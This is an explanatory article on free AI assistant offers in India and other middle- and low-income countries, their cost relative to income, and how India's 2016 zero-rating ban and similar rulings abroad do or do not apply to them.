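# Free AI assistants in low-income countries and whose values they carry

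## Free and subsidised AI assistants: what is offered and who pays

An AI assistant is a chat program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers requests by running a language model. Since mid-2025 several developers, some in partnership with mobile operators, have offered paid versions of their assistants free to people in India and other low- and middle-income countries. Supporters see the offers as a quick way to get a useful tool to people who could not pay for it. Critics are reminded of an older dispute over zero-rating, in which a mobile operator does not count use of a chosen service against the customer's data allowance. They ask what users give in return, how hard it will be to leave, and whose values an assistant made abroad reflects.

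A developer builds an assistant in stages. It first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token more likely. At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. People then write sample answers and rate the model's own, and the developer trains the model further towards the answers they prefer, a step known as human feedback. Many developers also describe how the model should behave in a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train and test the model against it. Choices about language and values enter at every stage, through the texts, the raters and the people who write the rules. Costs continue after training because every answer takes computing time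 on expensive chips, so somebody has to pay for a free assistant for as long as people use it.

### Four kinds of free access

The most common offer is a free tier, a limited version that anyone may use for as long as the developer keeps it open. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok have one, and Meta includes its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook at no charge, as Outlook Business reported in *AI Giants' India Push*. The developer pays for the computing and hopes that some free users will later buy a plan. Advertisers have begun to pay part of the cost. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show ads in India below ChatGPT's answers to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. According to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, the company wanted more revenue before a planned stock-market listing, and it kept the more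 expensive plans without ads.

Free tiers have become fairly generous. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Go?*, both free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, had unlimited everyday text chats by November 2026. Go adds more image generation, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory. The two plans therefore differ little for someone who mostly types questions and reads answers.

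A time-limited free subscription gives the user a paid plan for a set period, after which the user pays or returns to the free tier. The developer bears the whole cost of the offer, including lost fees from people who would have paid anyway. In the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, Tarun Pathak, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, described the aim as "to get Indians hooked on to generative AI before asking them to pay". He thought it would be significant if even 5% of free users subscribed. Mohammad Faisal of the research firm TechArc told Outlook Business that 10% or 20% of India's internet users would come to "hundreds of millions" of customers. That is somewhat high, since India had about a billion internet subscribers in mid-2025, which would make it 100 to 200 million. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not answer the BBC's questions,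 so this account of their motive is the analysts' interpretation. Automatic renewal at full price, where an offer includes it, fits that interpretation well.

The third kind, the telecom bundle, is a subscription that comes with a mobile plan at no added charge. The developer reaches the operator's customers, and the operator gives them a reason to stay or to move to a more expensive plan. The two companies usually keep private how they divide the cost. Airtel and Reliance, the Indian companies behind the largest bundles, did not disclose in their announcements what, if anything, they paid the developers. Reliance's operator Jio entered the market in 2016 with free calls and several months of free data, drew in millions of first-time internet users, and made its money later. Outlook Business describes that launch as the template for the AI offers, although an extra user probably costs more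 to serve with an assistant than with spare capacity on a mobile network.

Finally, with zero-rated data, the operator doesn't count the assistant's traffic against the customer's data allowance. The operator bears the cost of carrying that traffic, while the developer still pays for the computing. The user may not have a paid plan for the assistant. Text uses little data, so the saving matters mainly for voice, images and files. The operator hopes to attract customers, and the developer hopes for heavier use. India's telecoms regulator has barred this kind of pricing since 2016, which helps explain why the Indian offers are subscriptions.

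### The main offers

Bharti Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator, made the first of the large Indian offers on 17 July 2025. Airtel (2025) promised all 360 million of its customers, including those with only broadband or satellite television, a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an assistant that searches the web and answers with citations. Customers claimed the subscription, which Airtel valued at ₹17,000 (about $200), in Airtel's app. Perplexity Pro lets users choose among models from other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Perplexity was presumably giving away computing that it had to buy.

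Airtel customers had signed up for free Perplexity Pro on the understanding that they needed no payment card, but by January 2026 they had to add one to keep using it, as Business Today reported in *From free for a year to card on file* (2026). A copy of Perplexity's help page lists a credit card as a condition, with no charge during the free year, and gives 16 January 2026 as the closing date. People who had claimed the offer by then kept their twelve months, so the last subscriptions run out around January 2027. Airtel replaced the offer with a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design program, according to Rahul M (2026) in *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000*.

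Google made its largest Indian offer on 30 October 2025 through Jio, the country's biggest telecom operator. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025) describes 18 months of free access to the AI Pro plan, which included more use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, along with image and video generation, the study tool NotebookLM and two terabytes of storage. Reliance valued the package at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. Google had also offered Indian students a free year of the same plan, which TelecomTalk valued at ₹19,500, or ₹1,625 a month. These valuations are based on list prices, so they are a poor guide to what the offers cost Google or what recipients would have paid.

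The offer was at first limited to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, though Reliance said it would soon reach every Jio customer. Google executives Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) wrote more cautiously of every "eligible" user in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*. Mathrubhumi reported that Jio then dropped the age limit but still required an unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, so customers on cheaper plans had to spend more with Jio to get the free assistant. The subscription was part of a larger deal under which Reliance would sell Google's business AI service to Indian companies and widen access to Google's AI chips in India. The earliest free subscriptions last until the end of April 2027.

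OpenAI ran its promotion in India without an operator. It had launched ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, and on 28 October it announced a free year for people who signed up from 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported the offer but mistakenly gave ₹399 as the yearly price. New users and people on the free plan qualified, and OpenAI could end the promotion at any time, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025). The first free years ended in November 2026. The plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, as Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned.

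In August 2026, some Indian subscribers who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go were offered three months at ₹99 a month, a quarter of the normal rate. Kanchwala, in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reported that the offer could appear after a user filled in a cancellation survey, complained about the price and named Gemini as the alternative.

In Türkiye the benefit was mainly free data. On 11 June 2026 Vodafone Türkiye and OpenAI announced that all Vodafone customers, prepaid and contract, private and business, could use ChatGPT for 12 months without using their data allowance. Contract customers also got three free months of ChatGPT Go, which costs 250 lira a month there. Vodafone estimated the total benefit at about 1 billion lira (Öztürk, 2026, *Vodafone ve OpenAI'dan Dev İşbirliği*). That would pay for three months of Go for about 1.3 million people, with nothing left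 for the data, so Vodafone evidently did not expect every customer to take up the full offer. More than a million customers activated the data package in the first month (Telecompaper, *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month*).

Grameenphone in Bangladesh instead sells a single subscription, OneAI, which gives users access within the operator's app to models from several rival firms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese DeepSeek. Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform with OneAI launch* describes how customers pay from their mobile balance. They need no bank card and can switch between developers' models without a new subscription. Grameenphone earns money directly from the service and does not depend on any one developer's success.

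In August 2025, Google announced a free year of AI Pro for students in several countries, including Indonesia and Brazil. OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* page lists prices in Indonesian rupiah, Vietnamese dong, Colombian pesos, Nigerian naira and Tanzanian shillings. For subscriptions bought on the web, the company accepts Indonesia's GoPay wallet and Brazil's Pix transfers. For African countries, the page lists only credit and debit cards, not mobile money, the usual means of electronic payment in much of East Africa. Airtel and Perplexity limited their free year to India, although Airtel is also Africa's second-largest mobile operator and has customers in low-income countries such as Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

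### What a subscription costs against income

How much a free subscription matters depends on what the user would otherwise have to pay, relative to their income. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, where the World Bank put national income per head at roughly $84,000 in 2024, so the subscription costs about 0.3% of monthly income per head. ChatGPT Go costs ₹399 a month in India, about $4.50 at late-2025 exchange rates. Income per head there was roughly $2,650, so Go costs about 2% of the monthly figure. For the year to June 2026, the Bank classified a country as low-income if its 2024 income per head was $1,135 or less, which is at most $95 a month. In such a country, $20 would be at least 21% of monthly income per head.

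| | Income per head, per month | $4.50 a month | $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income country, at the Bank's ceiling | $95 | 5% | 21% |
| India | $220 | 2% | 9% |
| United States | $7,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% |

A $20 monthly plan takes the same share of the average Indian's income as a plan costing more than $600 a month would take of the average American's. Google AI Pro, at ₹1,950 a month, costs about a tenth of India's income per head, so most of the people who got it through Jio would never have bought it. OpenAI's Go plan is far more affordable at its Indian price, which OpenAI charges once the free year ends. If anything, the table understates the burden, because national income includes company profits and government revenue, and a few rich people pull the average up. A typical person therefore has less to spend than the second column suggests. The first row also assumes that OpenAI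 would charge the same price in a low-income country as it does in India.

### Who uses assistants, and where

Microsoft publishes the most regular international estimates of the share of people who used any generative AI product during a given period. Its September 2026 release covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The figures for 2025 below come from Microsoft (2026), and the regional figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The remaining figures come from two news reports, RYT9 (2026) from Thailand and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) from China.

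| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses. But people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use the technology at the start of the series and 1.78 times as likely at the end, so use grew at almost the same rate in both groups. The big Indian offers were made during this period. They did not close the gap, but nobody can measure their effect from a total for the whole South, which might have fallen further behind without them.

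Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data it collects itself, adjusted for device and operating system market shares, internet access and population. It probably has the least data on people who reach an assistant by phone, as they do with the Indian bundles and the Turkish offer, which makes the estimates less reliable for this subject. Microsoft also moved from half-yearly to quarterly figures in 2026. A shorter period should catch fewer occasional users, so the rise since 2025 may be somewhat larger than the figures show.

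*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), an OpenAI study of use up to the middle of 2025, found especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries, before most of the free subscriptions began. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index found that use of Claude per person rises with national income. India ranked second to the United States in total use but far lower in use per person. The two findings are compatible because use in a country can grow fast from a low base and still be well below use in richer countries.

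Income does not explain everything. The United States ranks only 21st in Microsoft's latest table, at 33%, while Singapore is at 64.3% and Thailand at 13.4%. Price is only one obstacle. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also names weak electricity supply, poor connections and a shortage of skills, none of which a free subscription removes. Rural India has about 46 internet subscriptions for every 100 people, according to an official count cited by Outlook Business.

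Most of the large offers have gone to middle-income countries. In the World Bank's classification for the year to June 2026, India and Bangladesh are lower-middle-income, and Türkiye, Indonesia and Brazil are upper-middle-income. People who write about free AI in "low-income countries" generally include middle-income countries too, or mean people with low incomes wherever they live, of whom India has a great many. In countries the Bank classes as low-income, people with free access usually get it through the standing free tier, over a connection they pay for. Evidence from Jio's or Airtel's customers only partly applies to these countries, because an Indian on a ₹349 plan already has a smartphone, a fast network and some of the cheapest mobile data in the world.

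## The zero-rating dispute in India and other countries

Mobile data in India was still expensive in 2015, when customers paid about ₹226 a gigabyte on average, according to the telecoms regulator's later figures. Airtel estimated that barely 30% of the population had internet access. That year Facebook and Airtel each tried to make a selection of websites and apps free to use. Their plans set off a public argument that lasted until the regulator banned the plans in February 2016. Critics of free AI assistants now treat the dispute as a precedent.

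To zero-rate a service, an operator identifies its traffic, usually by the server's address or the site name the phone sends when it connects, and leaves that traffic out of the customer's data count. A customer with one gigabyte a month who watches 600 megabytes of video still has the whole gigabyte if the video comes from a zero-rated app, but only 400 megabytes if it comes from a rival app. The rival can therefore lose that customer even if its product is just as good and its connection just as fast. Some operators charge the company behind the zero-rated app for the traffic, an arrangement called sponsored data.

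Net neutrality is the rule that network operators treat all internet traffic alike, whatever its content or source. Blocking or slowing a website clearly breaks this rule. Zero-rating is harder to classify because the operator changes only the price. Countries with similar net neutrality laws have reached opposite conclusions about it.

### Airtel Zero, Internet.org and Free Basics

Facebook brought its Internet.org service to India early in 2015 through Reliance Communications, a separate company from Jio's owner, Reliance Industries. Customers could open a few dozen simple websites, including Facebook, without buying data. Reliance Communications carried the traffic without payment from Facebook, hoping that some new users would become paying customers. Airtel followed in April with Airtel Zero, a sponsored-data scheme in which app companies would pay so that Airtel's customers could use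 their apps free. The online retailer Flipkart pulled out of talks to join within days, after a public backlash.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) was consulting the public about internet services that competed with telecom operators' calls and texts. A loose coalition of technology entrepreneurs, internet-freedom activists and free-software enthusiasts used the consultation to start a campaign called Save the Internet. By the time the consultation closed in April, people had sent TRAI more than a million emails supporting net neutrality, according to *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, a study of the controversy. In July, a government committee recommended that companies should not be allowed to bypass net neutrality, even for ostensibly public purposes.

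Facebook relaunched the service in September as Free Basics and opened it to any developer who met its technical conditions. The conditions excluded video and large images, among other things. Traffic passed through Facebook's servers. Facebook argued that a service open to all developers could not be discriminatory. The campaigners were not persuaded, because Facebook still set the conditions and most of the web did not meet them.

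In December 2015 TRAI opened a second consultation, on differential pricing, which means charging different data prices for different content. It also told Reliance Communications to suspend Free Basics in the meantime. Facebook responded with billboards, television spots and full-page newspaper advertisements, which reportedly cost $44 million. One advertisement featured Ganesh, a farmer in Maharashtra who had supposedly doubled his yield with techniques he learned through Free Basics. Facebook also sent its Indian users a notification with a ready-made message to the regulator, and TRAI received 1.35 million of these messages. The regulator complained that Facebook had turned a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated poll".

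Save the Internet had a template too, though people could edit it before sending. The mobile operators' association texted subscribers asking them to show support with a missed call, and claimed four million supporters in a week. None of these totals is a good measure of public opinion. The second round of written submissions, in which organisations and individuals answered each other's arguments, is more informative. *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'* counted 23 submissions in that round, 16 against every form of differential pricing and seven in favour.

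The opponents of Free Basics disagreed about how poor people should get online instead. Eleven of the 16 wanted the state to provide universal access, including for people who could not pay. Save the Internet was willing to leave this to the market, as long as operators respected net neutrality.

### The regulator's rule

TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016), issued on 8 February, prohibits an operator from charging different tariffs for data "based on the content accessed, transmitted or received by the consumer". It also prohibits any agreement with another company that has the same effect, so an operator cannot get round the rule by charging the normal price and arranging a refund. The ban covers both sponsored data and operator-funded zero-rating.

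An operator may cut the price of data for emergency services or during a grave public emergency, but it must report the cut to TRAI within seven working days. The ban also does not cover closed networks, which carry no data to or from the internet, unless an operator uses one to evade the ban. Price differences unrelated to content remain legal. TRAI's example was a limited amount of free data that customers can use on any website.

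TRAI can order an operator that breaks the rules to withdraw the tariff and pay ₹50,000 a day, up to ₹5 million. At early 2016 exchange rates, that was about $740 a day and at most $74,000, a trivial sum for a large operator and far less than Facebook reportedly spent on advertising. Operators presumably comply mainly because TRAI can make them withdraw the tariff and because they need to keep their licences.

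TRAI's main argument was that most Indians had never been online, and if operators chose which sites were free, the "knowledge and outlook" of new users would depend on that choice. TRAI also doubted Facebook's prediction that people would move on to the full internet. It asked how people who could not afford data before Free Basics would afford it afterwards. This argument is less convincing, because some people who could afford data may not have thought the internet worth the money until they tried it. TRAI itself called internet access an "experience good", which people can judge only by using it. It was arguing that clearer information about tariffs would not protect new users, but the same point supports giving them a free sample.

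The competition argument has held up better. Large content companies could pay or bargain to join a zero-rating scheme, but a start-up could not, and an operator might favour its own apps. TRAI also argued that because each operator depends on many other networks to deliver data, none should charge by content for traffic that it carries only part of the way. This does not seem to follow, since an Indian operator's retail prices do not change how a network in another country carries the data.

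TRAI considered judging each scheme separately, as the United States and the European Union then did. It rejected that approach, following the American legal scholar Barbara van Schewick's argument that companies would not know in advance what was legal, investigations would be slow and expensive, and the firms with the most money for lawyers would have an advantage over start-ups and users.

### Possible harm and observed harm

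Operators had told TRAI that nobody had shown any harm from differential pricing, and they were largely right. TRAI's explanation relies on words such as "may" and "could" and includes no measurements of how Free Basics had affected users or competitors in India. There was little to measure because the service had run for less than a year on one operator's network, and Airtel Zero had barely begun.

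TRAI replied that once operators started charging by content, the consequences might be impossible to measure or undo in the short to medium term. That is a sensible worry in markets where a service becomes more valuable as more people join it, because an early lead can become permanent. Without some limit, though, a regulator could use the same reasoning to ban almost any new way of charging for data. The evidence of benefit was no stronger. Facebook cited its own data from more than 35 countries to argue that Free Basics brought people online faster and encouraged them to use the wider internet, but outsiders could not check the figures.

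The operators also made a broader economic case, pointing out that railways, hotels, airlines and electricity companies charge different customers different prices. Airtel argued that about a billion Indians were still offline and sensitive to price, so operators needed the freedom to design cheap packages for them. MTS, a smaller operator, cited studies from many markets in which price differences often left customers better off overall.

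SaveTheInternet.in answered these points in its submission to TRAI. It argued that internet users, unlike railway passengers, also produce much of what other users go online for, so steering them towards a few sites affects what people create as well as what they read. The campaign did not object to cheap or free data, provided that people could use it as they liked. It also doubted that operators needed the extra revenue to pay for their networks. Himanshu Kapania, then head of the operator Idea Cellular, had told investors in July 2015 that customers who moved their texts and calls to internet apps bought enough extra data to make up the loss five or six times over.

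Nasscom, India's software industry association, proposed a compromise that would let operators accept payment from content companies for promotions of up to three months. SaveTheInternet.in objected that new services would still depend on an operator's permission. TRAI did not adopt the proposal.

### How other countries decided

Chile passed the first national net neutrality law in 2010, and in 2014 its regulator told operators to stop offering free access to social networks as a promotion. The Netherlands also had a strict ban on zero-rating, and India's telecom regulator, TRAI, cited both countries' bans. A Dutch court set aside the Netherlands' ban in 2017 because it went further than the European Union's 2015 regulation on open internet access, which did not mention zero-rating.

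The EU's Court of Justice then moved most of the way back to the Dutch position. In September 2020 it ruled against two plans from Telenor's Hungarian subsidiary. When customers had used up their data, Telenor blocked or slowed most traffic but let its chosen apps run at normal speed. Norway's regulator had raised the same objection years earlier, even though the Norwegian state is Telenor's majority owner, and SaveTheInternet.in quoted its statement to TRAI. In September 2021 the court went further in three German cases about Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom. It held that zero-rating chosen apps for commercial reasons was itself unequal treatment of traffic, whether or not the operator slowed anything else. Germany's regulator ordered both companies to end their offers the following year.

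Unlike India, Brazil has allowed zero-rating in practice. Its 2014 internet law requires equal treatment of traffic, but operators continued to zero-rate WhatsApp and social networks. The competition authority investigated the four largest operators and closed the case in 2017 without finding harm to competition.

Free Basics closed in Egypt at the end of 2015, about two months after its launch there, for reasons that had little to do with net neutrality. Facebook said that more than three million Egyptians had used it, a million of whom had not been online before. Officials said that a temporary permit had run out, but Reuters later reported that the government had wanted to use the service, which ran through Facebook's servers, for surveillance and that Facebook had refused.

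#### Colombia's Constitutional Court

The fullest recent judgment comes from Colombia, where three citizens challenged a clause in a 2011 law that let operators tailor offers to different groups of users without this counting as discrimination. The Constitutional Court struck the clause down in May 2025. Its reasoning, summarized in *Comunicado 24* (Corte Constitucional, 2025), overlaps a good deal with TRAI's. The court found that people tend to choose whatever seems free, so an operator that picks the free apps influences what they read and concentrates traffic on a few large platforms.

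Operators had argued that zero-rating messaging apps and social networks does not narrow anyone's view, because these services carry every sort of opinion. The court replied that someone who receives a claim in a free app has to use data to check it elsewhere. This is a better argument than the general one about diversity, because it rests on something specific that a person with no data left cannot do.

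The court found no conclusive evidence that a ban would leave poor people offline or raise their costs. It noted that zero-rated plans were often not the cheapest. Where other countries had restricted the practice, operators had competed by lowering data prices or offering free data for any use. The court also rejected on principle the idea that part of the internet is good enough for people who cannot pay for all of it.

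Three judges dissented. They thought that segmented offers helped poor people get online, that customers remained free to refuse them, and that the authorities should examine suspect plans individually. They also pointed out that many apps, such as those for weather forecasts or medical appointments, have little to do with public debate, so freedom of expression is a poor test for all apps. *Between Digital Equality and Effective Access*, by lawyers writing for the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, also criticized the court's use of net neutrality as rigid.

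The court delayed the effect of its ruling until a year after publication of the full text, so operators had until at least the end of May 2026 to change their plans. It also listed some offers that remain acceptable, including special rates for students or vulnerable groups and extra data that customers can use for anything.

#### Africa and South Africa's public-interest rule

Free Basics kept growing after its defeat in India, especially in Africa, where Facebook had launched Internet.org in Zambia in 2014. *Access Granted* (2020), by the media scholar Toussaint Nothias, found that the service was available in about 30 African countries by 2019. Nothias attributed the lack of a campaign like India's partly to Facebook's efforts to build relationships with civil-society groups, and partly to digital-rights activists having more urgent problems, such as governments shutting down the internet.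 The absence of protest is therefore weak evidence that people there were satisfied with the service.

When South Africa's regulator auctioned mobile spectrum in 2022, it required the winning operators to zero-rate websites run by public-benefit organisations and government bodies. Operators still treat some traffic differently, but the requirement avoids most of the competition problem because a public rule determines which sites qualify and companies cannot pay to be included. It does not resolve the Colombian court's objection to giving poor people only part of the internet, although free access to a clinic's website does not stop anyone from buying data for the rest.

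### Evidence from Free Basics and similar offers

The best-known survey on whether zero-rating brings people online came from the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition of companies, governments and campaign groups. The alliance surveyed about 8,000 mobile internet users in Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, and published the results in 2016. Of those who had used a zero-rated service, 88% had been online before. When asked which limits they would accept on a free or cheap connection, 82% of respondents preferred full internet access with a cap on time or data to unlimited use of a few sites.

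This counts against the main claim for Free Basics, though not decisively. Twelve percent of a very large number of users is still a lot of people. The survey relied on people's memories and covered various kinds of zero-rated offers, many of them sold as extras to existing customers, whereas Free Basics was supposed to reach people with no data at all. Facebook's Egyptian figures imply that about a third of users there were new. Neither source compared similar districts with and without the service, so neither shows how many of the new users would have come online anyway, perhaps a few months later.

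Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, tested Free Basics in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines for its report *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017). None of the six versions adequately covered the languages people used, and in Pakistan and the Philippines, which have dozens of languages each, the app came in only one local language. The testers found few local public services and a good deal of material from American and British companies. They also found that the service was set up so that Facebook could collect data on what people did across it. The six case studies show that opening the platform to every developer had not produced the local internet that Facebook described in its Indian campaign, though they cannot show how users' lives changed.

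Facebook's free offerings sometimes led to charges for users in countries such as Pakistan, Indonesia and the Philippines, according to internal company documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2022. Videos and other paid content were supposed to stay hidden in free mode, but software faults sometimes made them appear, and operators charged people who tapped on them. Facebook's staff estimated that these charges totaled $7.8 million a month by mid-2021, after adjusting for purchasing power, up from $1.3 million a year earlier. Most of these customers were on prepaid plans, so they might notice only when their credit ran out. Facebook said it was working to fix the faults.

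People who depend entirely on free access are also easy to miss in official figures. In an open letter about the Colombian case, the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works and its allies asked for statistics that separate people with full connections from those with only zero-rated offers. If a government counts both groups as online, a zero-rating scheme will appear to close the digital divide regardless of how much it helps its users.

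### Jio and the fall in data prices

Seven months after TRAI's decision, Jio launched its 4G network with free calls and data. According to the regulator, the average price of a gigabyte fell from ₹226 in 2015 to about ₹12 in 2018. Opponents of Free Basics often present this as vindication, because India refused free access to a limited set of websites and soon got cheap access to the whole internet. TRAI had explicitly allowed free data that could be used on any website, and Jio offered it on an unexpectedly large scale.

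The sequence does not show that the ban caused the fall in prices, however. Reliance had bought its first 4G spectrum in 2010 and spent years building the network, so its plan to enter with very cheap data was older than the dispute. We also can't know what would have happened if TRAI had allowed Free Basics. Jio might have made it irrelevant, since hardly anyone needs a few free text pages when a gigabyte costs ₹12. Or the established operators might have offered free WhatsApp and Facebook and kept enough customers to slow Jio down. The Colombian court's remark about operators cutting prices after bans has the same weakness if it rests on the Indian experience.

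Jio's launch provoked a separate dispute over selling below cost. In a filing to the telecoms tribunal, Airtel called the free services predatory and accused TRAI of letting Jio break the rules on promotional offers, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel slams Trai for allowing Jio to continue with promotional offers*. India's competition authority rejected a similar complaint in 2017 because Jio, as a new entrant, did not dominate the market. Developers of AI assistants are also giving away an expensive service to win users, and anyone challenging them under competition law would probably first have to show that one of them was dominant.

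Cheap data did not connect everyone. At the end of March 2026, rural areas still had only 48 internet subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 127 in cities, according to The Week's *India crosses 1.09 billion internet users, but the rural digital divide persists* (2026). Free Basics would have left out many of the same people because it also required a phone and a signal.

### How the 2016 rule applies to AI assistants

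The 2016 rule concerns the price of data, which the large Indian AI bundles do not change. A Jio customer with free Gemini uses the same data allowance per megabyte on Gemini as on ChatGPT or a cricket website. Reliance is giving away a subscription to a service that runs over the network, much as operators have long included Netflix or Disney+ Hotstar in their plans, so such an offer seems to fall outside the rule. The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI* reached the same conclusion soon after the first bundle appeared. The rule seems even less likely to apply to ChatGPT Go's free year, because no operator took part.

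One could argue that the rule prohibits free AI subscriptions, since TRAI's explanation also condemns arrangements that "in effect make accessing some content cheaper", and a free subscription makes one assistant cheaper to use. But the clause it explains covers only arrangements that amount to discriminatory tariffs for data, and the wider reading would outlaw every streaming bundle in India. TRAI has the final word on what the rule means, so it could adopt that reading, though it would be a considerable stretch.

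The exception for closed networks might become more important. If an operator ran an assistant in its own data centre and customers reached it without using the internet, the operator could let them use it without counting it against their data allowance. TRAI would have to decide whether the arrangement was a genuine private network or a way to evade the ban. An assistant suits such a set-up better than most services because a model can answer many questions without fetching anything from the web. An assistant that searched the web would be harder to defend as part of a closed network.

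TRAI's reasons for the rule apply only partly to the Jio and Airtel offers. TRAI feared that new users would know only a few selected sites. These offers went to people who already had the whole internet and could use a rival assistant's free tier at the same data price, so the most serious objection to Free Basics does not apply. The concern about competition remains, because a small Indian developer cannot match 18 free months from Google or get the same place in an operator's app. In Analytics India Magazine, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia warned that operators were turning from a channel into a filter. *India's Telecom-AI Bundles* (2025), an article from the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, argues that existing regulations were not designed for such deals. An assistant may influence a new user's outlook more than a list of free sites would, because it writes the answers itself, but a rule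 about data prices is poorly suited to addressing that.

Vodafone Türkiye's offer of a year of ChatGPT without data charges is zero-rating in the strict sense. According to *Vodafone and OpenAI Announce Landmark ChatGPT Partnership for Users*, a senior OpenAI executive praised the deal for removing data barriers. Customers who prefer Gemini or DeepSeek still pay for the data. Customers presumably also pay when they follow a link in ChatGPT's answer to check whether it is right. The Colombian court identified the same problem with free messaging apps.

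An Indian operator could not legally make this offer. The offer would also conflict with the EU court's 2021 rulings. As a result of those rulings, Vodafone had to withdraw its zero-rated passes in Germany. Türkiye is outside the EU and has no equivalent of India's rule. Its telecoms authority evidently did not stop the launch, but it is unclear whether the authority has formally considered the offer.

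In India, TRAI does not appear to have ruled on the AI bundles. The closest it has come is a draft framework, released in October 2026, that would make operators answerable for failures of the AI they use in their networks and services, including systems bought from suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Comments closed on 27 November. The draft seems aimed at AI that operators use to run their own business. It is unclear whether a Gemini subscription that Jio passes on to a customer counts as one of Jio's services, which would make Jio answerable for Gemini's mistakes, or is simply Google's product.

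In 2026, Indian officials have been occupied with a net neutrality dispute about speed. Airtel introduced a priority service for its monthly-contract customers using network slicing, which divides a 5G network into separate virtual networks with different performance. PSU Watch's *TRAI's early assessment suggests new Airtel Priority plans do not violate net* reported that a parliamentary committee worried in May that prepaid customers would suffer. An unnamed source told the press that the telecom regulator, TRAI, had formed a preliminary view that the plans did not obviously break the rules. On 1 December, TRAI issued regulations that require operators to check their capacity before they launch a slice, according to The New Indian Express' *TRAI caps congestion for telcos’ 5G cells at 1%* (2026).

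Airtel's plans group customers by what they pay, regardless of which apps they use. But Rahul Vatts, the company's chief regulatory officer, told an industry conference in October that operators should explore separate network slices for uses such as business video calls, and called for a review of net neutrality. Business Standard's *Telecom leaders call for net neutrality relook, flexibility in 5G slicing* (2026) reports that Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who helped lead Save the Internet, opposed the idea at the same event. If an operator gave its partner's assistant a faster slice but charged the usual price for data, the 2016 rule would not apply. The government's 2018 net neutrality principles, which Vatts wants to reopen, would apply instead because they require equal treatment in speed.

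## Three views of free assistants

India's rule on data prices largely does not restrict free AI subscriptions, so people argue about whether the offers are good for users and their countries. Some put access first and welcome the offers. Others object to what the provider gets in return, either because they think it harms competition or because they see the exchange as a form of colonialism. A third group wants countries or language communities to build or control their own assistants. Many people combine these positions. For example, one of the best-known defenders of wide access also wants poor countries to guard their data closely.

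### Access first

Companies that give assistants away say they are widening access. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI wanted to help more Indians "easily access and benefit from advanced AI", according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Go 1-Year Free Access Rolls Out In India*. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, spoke of bringing AI to all 1.45 billion Indians. Airtel (2025) gave examples of who would benefit: a student in Rajkot organising research, a homemaker in Kanyakumari looking for quick answers, and a busy professional planning a family holiday. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states the principle that AI should be "freely available" and that control of it and its benefits should not be held by a few people.

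The holiday planner could presumably manage without free AI, and a company's account of its own generosity is weak evidence. But the case for access does not need generous companies. Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University who has spent two decades doing fieldwork in countries such as India and Brazil, makes it without them. She is not entirely independent, since her research group works with Google and Adobe, though she is also scathing about the power of large technology companies. Put together from her work and the companies' statements, the argument is:

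1. Many people in poorer countries have no good teacher, doctor or counsellor to turn to, and public services will not reach them soon.
2. An assistant that sometimes makes mistakes is better than no help at all.
3. Most of these people cannot pay for a capable assistant. Some companies will pay for them now, while a public or local assistant of the same quality is years away, if it ever comes.
4. People can judge for themselves whether the help is worth what they give up for it.

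One view is that people who cannot pay gain more from a capable assistant now than from a better arrangement later, so governments should fix the problems with free offers without withdrawing them.

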